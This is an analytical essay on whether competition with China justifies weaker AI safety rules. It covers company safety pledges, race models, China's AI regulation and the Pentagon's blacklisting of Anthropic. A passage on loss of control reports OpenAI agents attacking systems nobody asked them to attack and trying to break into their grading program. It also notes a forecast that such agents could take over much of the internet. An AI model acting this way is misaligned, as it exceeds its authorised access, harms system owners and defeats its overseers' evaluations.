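| AI Action Plan, AGORA copy | Free speech | Electricity and data | Asserted | Not discussed | Safety research; "prudent" state laws stay |
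| Article, Cruz | Freedom from state coercion | A national AI plan | A British example | Not discussed | Existing laws; conditions on waivers |
| Order on state laws, White House | American supremacy | None stated | Simpler compliance | Only a light federal standard | Exceptions such as child safety |
| Hegseth memorandum, Department of War | American military lead | None stated; America leads | Asserted | Not discussed | Statutes still apply |
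| OpenAI submission, Lehane | Democratic AI | Central direction; freedom from state and copyright law | Explained | Not discussed | Voluntary testing |

Most of these people also recommended measures that don't change safety rules, such as building power plants, limiting exports of advanced chips to China or hiring more engineers. They presented these as additions to deregulation, and none of them asked whether such measures would be enough without deregulation.

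### Promises that depend on competitors

AI companies have also loosened promises they made voluntarily. After employees protested in 2018 against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google pledged not to build weapons, or surveillance technology that violated international norms. It dropped both pledges in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They did not say that the pledges had helped China. Google kept a general commitment to human oversight, international law and human rights. The surveillance pledge was closer than the weapons pledge to the values they said democracies should protect, because building weapons for a democracy need not threaten anyone's freedom at home.

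In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions are more detailed than those in most race arguments, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. It also did not promise to restore the old safeguards if the competitor improved, whereas a state carrying out a lawful reprisal must stop once its opponent obeys the law again.

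Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had gone further than either company. In 2023 it promised to pause training more capable models if its safety measures had not kept up. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It also said that one company could not achieve some of the strongest security measures alone, and that governments had been slow to act. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to regular public reports on risk. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, told Time that without clear thresholds the danger might grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

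The rivals in Anthropic's argument include OpenAI and Google as well as Chinese companies, and the value it aims to protect is safety. This makes the last step hard to satisfy, because Anthropic gave up a safety commitment to remain able to protect safety. The argument is still coherent, since a pause by one developer might achieve very little, like a refusal by Glover's scientist. But each AI company can release its own system, so a less cautious company may add to the danger rather than just replace another. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor had already created a serious risk, on the grounds that its own contribution would then be small. If every developer reasons this way, each can truthfully say that it added little to the risk.

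### The argument in China

Chinese officials have started from the same premise. In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a national AI plan that called AI a new focus of international competition. The plan said that the major developed countries were using AI to strengthen their national security, and that China had to take the initiative. The Obama administration had published its own reports on AI nine months earlier.

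Chinese business leaders have also concluded that caution is dangerous. In 2023, after Elon Musk and many researchers signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, replied that failing to develop the technology was the greatest insecurity. Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment, written almost three years later, is very similar.

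China also loosened a set of AI rules in 2023. The April draft would have required companies to guarantee that their chatbots' training data was accurate. After companies and scholars objected, the final version in July required them only to take effective steps to improve its accuracy, and exempted models that were not available to the public. Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), argue that Beijing relaxes its control of technology when it feels economically weak or behind the United States, and tightens it when it feels confident. Officials weakened the accuracy requirement to help companies compete, but kept the censorship that protects the party by still requiring chatbots to uphold "core socialist values".

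Chinese officials usually sound more cooperative in public diplomacy. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI and warned against letting the technology become the preserve of a few countries. He may have been sincere, or he may have said what any government would say when it is behind. Either way, Chinese advocates of faster AI development can now quote an American plan titled *Winning the Race*, and their American counterparts can quote China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

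### Amodei's limit

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a limit in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, a month before his company dropped its commitment to pause. He argued that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He accepted most of the race argument, as he thought China the most worrying of those adversaries and believed that democracies needed powerful AI to resist it. His rule tests the last step of that argument, which is whether the value being protected will survive.

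Amodei applied the argument differently to four uses of AI. He would never allow a democracy to use AI for mass surveillance of its own people or mass propaganda aimed at them. He warned that much of this surveillance might be legal in the United States, because the law was written before a machine could listen to every conversation in a public place and work out who disagreed with the government. He therefore suggested new laws on civil liberties, or even a constitutional amendment. He found fully autonomous weapons and AI that makes strategic decisions harder to judge, because they have legitimate uses in defence. He would permit them with great care and close oversight. He mainly feared that a handful of people could control an army of drones without needing soldiers, who sometimes refuse to obey tyrants.

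Amodei's rule is narrower than the Church Committee's principle against adopting the enemy's tactics, but it is still hard to apply in borderline cases. Any large military programme makes a country slightly more like its rival, and Amodei did not say how much resemblance is too much. He was clearest about uses of AI that would let a government control its own citizens. That standard would rule out the FBI's COINTELPRO but allow the submarine campaign against Japan. The rule is less clear about the treatment of foreigners, such as when a democracy watches another country's whole population in a way it has forbidden itself to do at home.

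Pentagon officials found such limits too strict, at least when a company tried to impose them. Hegseth said in a speech three days after his memorandum that he would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Emil Michael, who runs the department's research, argued in February that the law already restricted surveillance of Americans, that people had to trust the military to some extent, and that the country had to prepare for what China was doing. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the armed forces. Luckey has a point about who should decide, and Amodei partly concedes it by preferring new laws, but this is not an objection to the limits themselves, since Congress could adopt them. Michael's appeal to trust is weaker, given what American agencies did in secret during the Cold War.

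Others find the rule too loose. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons designed to target people. Amodei would not rule out such weapons. The physicist Max Tegmark had objected to Amodei's whole approach in his 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*. Amodei had recently proposed that a coalition of democracies should build powerful AI first and use the lead to set terms for everyone else. Tegmark replied that nobody knew how to control a system much more intelligent than people, so the country that built it first would lose control of it and nobody would win the race.

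Amodei's rule restricts what a democracy does with AI but not how carefully companies build it, so it does not address Tegmark's concern. A company that skips its safety tests does not make the United States any more like China, but it may cause the disaster that Tegmark fears. Amodei took that danger seriously and proposed slowing China down. He argued that if democracies stopped selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, they would gain a few years in which they could be more careful.

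## Does competition with China justify weaker AI safety?

Abiri (2025), who teaches law at a Peking University school in Shenzhen, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that people who want to loosen AI safety rules because of China rely on three mistaken assumptions. They assume that a lead in AI will last, that safety rules slow development enough to matter, and that a faster but less supervised programme makes a country safer. The case for these assumptions is sometimes stronger than he allows, especially on whether a lead could last.

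### How far ahead is the United States?

Abiri relied on Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, which used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On a test of competition mathematics, the gap fell from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 in about a year. Both gaps narrowed even though the United States had roughly ten times China's computing power for AI and more than ten times its private investment.

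Such scores can make a lead look smaller than it is. If two models both answer nearly every question correctly, their scores will be close even if one is much better at harder work. Measuring the lead in months avoids this problem. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. The 2026 edition of the AI Index put the American lead in Arena scores at 2.7 percent that March, slightly larger than it had been a year earlier. In December 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind, and the American lead had neither closed nor grown much.

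Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, is one reason the gap between American and Chinese AI has narrowed. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. They also mention that a DeepSeek model often identified itself as ChatGPT, but this is weaker evidence, since the model could have learned to do so from the many ChatGPT answers on the internet. Reuters reported in November 2026, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, that one American official described distillation as Washington's main explanation for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

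If the American official is right, building faster is a poor way to extend the lead, because each new American model also gives Chinese companies something better to copy. Stricter checks on who opens an account and better protection against theft would do more to preserve it. These measures would restrain American companies and sacrifice little safety or freedom. Anyone who uses the race to justify weaker rules has to show that no less harmful response would work, and these measures are an obvious alternative.

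### Could a short lead become a lasting one?

In the AI Action Plan, the White House compared AI competition with China to the space race, which had a clear end when Americans landed on the Moon. Arbel and Tokson answer that the AI race has no finish line. The United States could keep a lead permanently only by conquering China, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it into submission, and no official has proposed any of these. Otherwise, any lead would be temporary.

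They also argue that discoveries in AI spread unusually fast. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that worked through a problem at length before answering. The company kept its methods secret, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a similar model four months later. By contrast, Western countries have kept their lead in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make the most advanced chips for decades, because the know-how lies in factories and skilled workers. Supporters of racing can fairly say that AI depends on such chips, and on data centres that few countries can afford. But this is a reason to protect chip technology and build power stations, neither of which requires weaker safety tests.

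The strongest argument that a lead could last is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building better ones. Suppose, for illustration, that capability doubles every six months and that the United States is six months ahead, so its systems are twice as capable as China's. If both sides continue at this rate, the ratio stays at two. Now suppose that American systems become good enough at research to cut the doubling time to one month. China's systems reach the same level six months later, by which time the American ones have doubled six times and are 64 times as capable. China then speeds up too, but if both sides keep doubling every month, the ratio stays at 64.

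Arbel and Tokson replied to this case in May 2026. They expected diminishing returns, and thought progress would eventually depend on hardware and electricity, where China has some advantages. They also thought China would soon catch up once its systems began to improve themselves. The limits on hardware and electricity are plausible, but as the example shows, China would not catch up just by entering the same cycle later. It would need American progress to slow down first, or it would need to copy the American systems.

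The evidence for self-improvement has also grown since May. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Amodei heads Anthropic and has an interest in making its products sound powerful, but he used this claim to argue for slowing down.

So a short lead might become a large one, but it would be useful only if a government could do something decisive with it. Even a very capable AI system might not be able to disable China's nuclear weapons, many of which are not connected to any network. The lead would also end at once if China stole a copy of the leading system. The months of fastest progress would be the worst time to skip safety tests, because developers would be delegating their research to systems they had had very little time to check.

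### How much do safety rules slow developers?

Supporters of deregulation argue that every dollar and week a company spends on compliance is lost to development, and that investors and researchers will move to countries with fewer rules. Banking provides evidence for this. Abiri reports that the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. Nine in ten small banks said their compliance costs had gone up, and many stopped offering some kinds of loans.

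Abiri answers that well-designed rules can help companies. Britain's financial regulator lets selected firms test new products under supervision, and these firms got approval in 40 percent less time than usual and raised about 15 percent more money. This is good evidence for flexible rules, but it doesn't show that approval places no burden on companies. He also cites a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main driver of growth, but it covered digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

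His example of medicines supports both sides. Before 1992, when Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees to pay for more staff, the agency took a median of 26.6 months to review a new drug. The median later fell to 9.9 months, even though the agency was approving more drugs, so better-funded regulators can work faster. But 9.9 months is still longer than the average American lead over China, so a review of AI models that took as long could use up the whole lead.

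Few people have proposed rules that would cause such a long delay. Requiring companies to publish a safety plan or report serious accidents hardly delays a model. In November, Amodei proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. One such wait would reduce a seven-month lead to four or five months. If China did not wait as well, repeated delays could eventually use up the rest, though Chinese companies that depend on distillation would also have less to copy. The length of the delay matters a good deal, but people who say that safety rules will let China win the race rarely estimate it.

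### Is China really unregulated?

In January 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, defended the repeal of President Biden's order on AI safety. Sacks wrote that the order had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same, and added, "Obviously not". China's binding rules on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) had taken effect seventeen months earlier.

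Since August 2023, China has required any company offering the public a generative AI service that can influence opinion to pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the government. Under a technical standard issued in February 2024, companies should prepare at least 2,000 test questions, including some that the model is meant to refuse. Other rules require labels on AI-generated content. By March 2025, 346 services had registered.

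In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), a study of American views of China, Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese government race to build superintelligence, and that talk of one could help to create it. Abiri cites him as saying that China's 2023 AI rules were "quite heavy-handed" and that some analysts in China expected them to slow Chinese companies more than Western ones. For example, Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while officials assessed it.

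The ERNIE Bot delay contradicts Sacks, but it is also some evidence against Abiri's own claim that rules need not slow companies down. He writes that most leading Chinese models later got through the process within weeks. Regulators get faster with practice, so the first company to go through a new process may face a long delay even if later ones do not. The delay applied to public release, so Baidu could keep improving the model in the meantime.

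China's rules restrain dangerous AI less than one would expect from their number. Officials mainly check whether a model will produce politically unacceptable content, and a model can pass that test but still be hard to control or help someone make a weapon. The legal scholar Angela Zhang argues that China applies its AI rules leniently, which may give its companies a short-term advantage. The rules also do not cover models kept from the public, so an American law that delayed the training of new models could restrict American companies while Chinese companies remained free to train theirs. Ó hÉigeartaigh's point about intentions also needs some qualification, because President Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that China had to master advanced chips and basic software, while warning of "unprecedented risks". The government seems to want to depend less on America, which is compatible with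 either racing or caution.

In broad terms, China regulates speech strictly and the development of powerful models lightly, so the claim that it gains from having no rules is mostly false. Dropping American safety rules would not copy China, because China requires companies to get government approval before they release a product. The nearest American equivalent would be official approval of what chatbots may say.

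### Does a faster programme make a country safer?

The case for speed starts with deterrence. The political scientist A.F.K. Organski argued that peace is more likely when one side is much stronger, because the stronger side can get what it wants without fighting and the weaker side would be foolish to attack. If AI comes to decide military strength, a democracy would be safer if it had the best systems. Advanced AI can also help defenders find and fix weaknesses in their software before an enemy exploits them.

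Abiri replies that removing safeguards worsens each of the dangers he considers, because enemies can use American models too. In the next year or so he worries mainly about propaganda and cyberattacks, and after that about AI that helps people make biological weapons. In the longer run he fears systems that nobody can control.

His argument is more persuasive for some of these dangers than others. Labels on AI-generated videos would help people recognise some fakes, but a foreign intelligence service would use a model that adds no label. Still, such labels barely slow the development of frontier models, so even someone certain of a race could support them. The same is true of checking orders for synthetic DNA, which would make it harder to turn an AI system's advice into a real pathogen, whichever country built the system.

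Loss of control is different, because a careless developer endangers its own country first. In the summer of 2026, a group of AI agents from OpenAI attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. According to Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with OpenAI, they also tried to break into the program grading their work. They did little damage, and Amodei acknowledged that milder incidents had occurred at Anthropic. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. That forecast may be wrong, but American companies have the most capable systems, so they would be the most likely source of such an accident, and a faster American programme would not protect the country from it.

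Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a country would harm its own interests by racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. In such a race, a government would make reaching AGI first its top priority, avoid regulating its own developers, and try to slow down those in other countries.

A large lead can also frighten the rival. Arbel and Tokson note that a government expecting to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack while it still could. It might do so because of a false estimate, just as American officials nearly took other steps because of one during the missile gap. Fear can also influence the side that is trying to win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a risk of more than 10 percent of losing control of AI if falling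 behind seemed worse. Hegseth's memorandum, which put speed ahead of perfect alignment, shows that this way of comparing risks is already official policy, though on a much smaller scale.

If China alone had a system that could break into any computer, Americans would be less safe however carefully their own companies behaved. This is a good argument for staying ahead, but it supports weaker safety only if the speed gained reduces this danger by more than it increases other dangers.

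### A model of the race

In a technical report, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a simple mathematical model to ask how competition affects safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and three quantities determine what happens:

- *Capability*, c, is a team's skill. It is a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is large, skill usually decides the race, and when it is small, cutting safety makes more difference.
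- *Safety*, s, is the level of precaution that a team chooses, from 0 for none to 1 for complete.
- *Enmity*, e, is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 it thinks another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

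Suppose two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2 know each other's capabilities, which are 1.6 for the stronger team and 1.3 for the weaker. The weaker team would give up nearly all its precautions to win, since it regards losing as no better than a disaster. If it takes none, its score is 1.3. The stronger team can then be sure of winning only if it keeps its safety at or below 0.3, which means at least a 70 percent chance of disaster. If their capabilities had differed by at least 1, the stronger team could have taken every precaution and still won.

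Averaged over all possible pairs of capabilities, the risk of disaster for two teams with public information, when μ is at least e, is

(μ − e)³ / (3eμ²) − μ / (3e) + 1.

With e = 1 and μ = 2 this is 1/12 − 2/3 + 1 = 5/12, or about 42 percent.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. Strong teams are then careful and usually win, and the risk of disaster is 1/3. If neither team knows even its own capability, a team that cuts safety slightly gains exactly as much from extra victories as it loses from extra disasters, so neither has a reason to make the cut and the risk is zero.

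| Two teams | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Knowing a rival's position can therefore raise the risk, because a team that sees a close competitor cuts its precautions to stay ahead. But public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and skill matters less, as the bottom row of the table shows. Public information also helps when it reveals that the rival is far behind, as the photographs of Soviet missile sites eventually did.

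Halving enmity while keeping μ at 2 nearly halves the risk. Vice President Vance has warned that if America paused, people might end up "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Someone who believes this should set enmity close to 1. But Chinese leadership in AI could mean something much milder, such as lost export markets, and someone who expected that would accept far less risk to avoid it.

In this simplified model, the teams choose once and cannot make an agreement or watch each other's precautions. Cutting safety also always makes a team faster, which is the claim in dispute. But even on that assumption, the model does not support weaker safety as a national policy. Cutting precautions makes sense for each team only because the other may do the same, and both end up facing a risk that neither would have chosen alone.

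### What happens when rivals can stop?

Later researchers have changed the assumptions and got different answers. *To regulate or not* (2019), for example, models a race over many rounds in which developing safely takes extra resources and is slower. The outcome depends on how near the goal is, because developers who are many steps away have more time in which an accident could happen.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the players race no matter how bad a disaster would be, provided the winner gains a large advantage and everyone shares the disaster. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) found that self-interested countries could rationally agree to a moratorium on superintelligence. Agreement was possible over a wider range of conditions when the winner's advantage was smaller and there was moderate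 uncertainty. If Arbel and Tokson are right that leads in AI fade quickly, the advantage is small and a pause is easier to agree on, but exaggerating the advantage makes agreement harder.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents the most useful of these models for present policy. In it, two companies keep improving their technology, and every advance raises the risk of a disaster that would end the profits of both. Either can stop for good at any time and keep earning money from what it has already built. Once the risk of disaster outweighs the extra profit from going further, each would rather stop, provided the other does too.

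If each company can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because each knows that if it stops, its rival will notice and have no reason to go on alone. But if news of a stop arrives slowly, the companies may race until disaster is certain, and they always do so if each strongly suspects that the other would never stop. At moderate levels of trust, somewhat faster monitoring may not help, because it can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first. Only very fast monitoring solves the problem in that case.

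This does not contradict Armstrong and colleagues, because the information is different. A company has a reason to hurry if it knows a rival is close behind, but a reason to stop if it knows the rival has stopped. An agreement between the United States and China would depend mostly on each government knowing that the other side has stopped, which neither can easily find out because much of the work takes place inside private data centres. The companies in the model also weigh disaster only against their own profits, so they may stop far too late for everyone else.

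*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which real people in a race chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind led them to take more risks. The stakes were small, so this is weak evidence about governments. But if officials react the same way, a speech that wrongly describes a country as losing could make its AI programme more dangerous.

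### Company leaders ask to slow down

Several people who had stressed the race have since asked for a slowdown. In 2023 Amodei told the Senate that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries "who do not share our values". In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed but said a pause would be very hard to enforce. That July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support international work on ways to pace AI development.

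Amodei made his own proposal in September, citing faster self-improvement and the incident with OpenAI's agents. He wanted AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. He also wanted companies in democracies to agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and their governments to seek any agreement with China that they could verify. Hassabis, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported the idea.

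In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law for frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and resident evaluators. It would also limit how quickly a company could use its newest model to build the next one, and let the government block training that was too risky. He still opposed a general pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and still wanted to keep advanced chips from China. Amodei therefore agreed with the race argument about the threat but rejected its conclusion that America must loosen its safety rules. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports his earlier view that a lead gives developers time to be careful, if the lead is large enough.

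Anthropic took some of these steps before any law required them. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed the training of a model. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the delay at six weeks or more and notes that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shorter wait could mean that it is less worried than it sounds. It would also make sense if the company were willing to wait longer only if its competitors had to do the same.

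Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and was about to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in limiting the pace. Sacks made a related objection after the November essay, when he accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", which means shaping rules to benefit the companies they are meant to control. In September he had said that AI companies were free to slow down by themselves. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he preferred making companies pay for harm their products caused over requiring approval in advance. He also told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

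The accusation resembles the suspicion of large companies that Vance expressed in Paris. It is a reasonable warning, since Anthropic can afford resident evaluators and lawyers that a new company cannot. Congress could reduce this problem by applying the rules only to the most capable models and having the government, not the companies, choose the evaluators. But Amodei's motives do not determine whether the danger is real, and a rule can benefit both Anthropic and the public.

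Liability, which Sacks prefers, gives companies a good reason to prevent ordinary harm, but no company could pay for a disaster that cost more than everything it owned. Voluntary restraint doesn't solve the problem that Hassabis and Amodei described in January either, because each company would still have to trust the others to slow down.

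## Is the United States copying China's control of technology companies?

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to make Anthropic supply its AI without limits on how the armed forces could use it. Critics compared the threat with military-civil fusion, China's policy of opening civilian technology to its armed forces. Experts disagree about how often the Chinese government compels companies to cooperate, and the fairness of the comparison depends partly on the answer.

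### How military-civil fusion works

Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 he set up and chaired a commission to direct it. Officials pursue it mostly with money, by opening defence contracts to private bidders, investing state funds in useful companies and paying universities for research. The policy does not itself oblige a company to work for the army, but some Chinese laws impose related duties. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support intelligence work, and a 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the state requisition civilian property in a war or similar emergency.

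In a 2021 report, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued that fusion was still largely an aspiration, partly because state-owned arms makers protected their position. FDD, a Washington research group that favours a hard line on China, overstated the policy's effect when it told the American government in 2025 that fusion "will ensure the rapid weaponization of any private-sector innovation". The Chinese military does buy AI widely. CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* describes how it draws on private companies and civilian universities, and quotes the analyst Cole McFaul, who was surprised by the range of technologies it wanted. But companies that bid for contracts usually want the money, so these purchases are not evidence that the state compels them.

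A Chinese company that refuses an official has little protection, so officials seldom need to give a formal order. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the authorities halted the sale of shares in his payments company, Ant Group, which had expected to raise more than $34 billion. Regulators did have real concerns about Ant's lending. The next April the authorities fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. Alibaba accepted the fine without going to court, and Ma largely withdrew from public life.

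### Two limits on the use of Claude

Anthropic had been a willing military supplier. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024. The company had obtained a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

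In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Hegseth extended this demand to other suppliers in a memorandum on AI, which gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts, according to Holland & Knight. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei defended the limit on surveillance much as he did in his January essay. He defended the limit on weapons by saying that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control them by itself, an objection that could disappear as the technology improved.

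Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from defence work. He might instead obtain Claude without restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president require companies to put government orders first. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

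Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), this was the first time the designation had been applied to an American company.

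On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Officials who believed Anthropic might sabotage their systems would hardly have been so keen to sign a contract with it. The email suggests they were using the designation at least partly to bargain.

Anthropic also had commercial reasons for its behaviour. The dispute won it customers, and Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's store that weekend, although Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Vox's *The one question everyone should be asking after OpenAI’s deal* (2026) notes that Anthropic has a deal with Palantir, a data company that works for American immigration enforcement. Anthropic's rule on surveillance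 protected Americans but did not mention people in other countries.

### OpenAI's agreement and the employees' letters

Hours after the government blacklisted Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Sam Altman said OpenAI had the same two limits as Anthropic. But the contract allowed "all lawful purposes", and the law does not stop the government from buying Americans' location records, browsing histories and credit card data from private companies. Before advanced AI, officials could do little with so much information. OpenAI kept the right to build in technical safeguards and have its engineers work alongside officials. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Vox that those engineers could report a problem to OpenAI, but OpenAI would have no right to make the Pentagon stop.

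Within days Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI amended it to say that the Pentagon would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data it had bought. This closed much of the gap that critics had found, although "intentionally" leaves room for information collected by accident, and OpenAI has published only parts of the contract. The amendment also weakens the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Officials accepted a limit on surveillance from OpenAI, so the principle that no supplier may set limits was less firm than Hegseth had claimed.

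By 4 March more than 900 employees of OpenAI and Google had signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They wrote that the Pentagon was "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in", and asked their leaders to refuse the same two uses. That fear leads to a race argument between companies, the kind of argument that had already loosened their safety promises. The signatories hoped to prevent this by showing where everyone stood, but OpenAI had already reached its agreement. In a second letter, more than 175 founders, investors and engineers asked the Pentagon to withdraw the designation and Congress to examine whether such powers were appropriate against an American company. Some OpenAI and Google employees also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor.

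### Two rulings under two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The broader Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers manipulation by "any person".

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, which violated the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also set aside the designation under Section 3252. Michael's memorandum had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model it had delivered, or see what the military typed into it. The law required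 Hegseth to find that less drastic measures were not reasonably available, and nothing in the record showed that he had considered any. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers argued at a hearing that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot check them as it would check hardware. The models are hard to check, but so are OpenAI's. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

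The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that it upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the ruling most fully. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so the company could be a risk even with noble intentions. Anthropic influences how each new version of Claude behaves, and the Pentagon could not use systems "trapped in amber". This argument is stronger than the one about disabling Claude, particularly because Hegseth wants the newest models and so depends on suppliers continually.

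The two courts disagreed most clearly about free speech. Lin thought the government had wanted to make an example of a critic. The majority in Washington thought the government had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and would have done so whatever the company said in public. The Pentagon made its demand before the dispute became public, which supports the majority's view, but Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press as a reason for the designation, which supports Lin's. The courts disagreed less than it seems about the definition of risk, because the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

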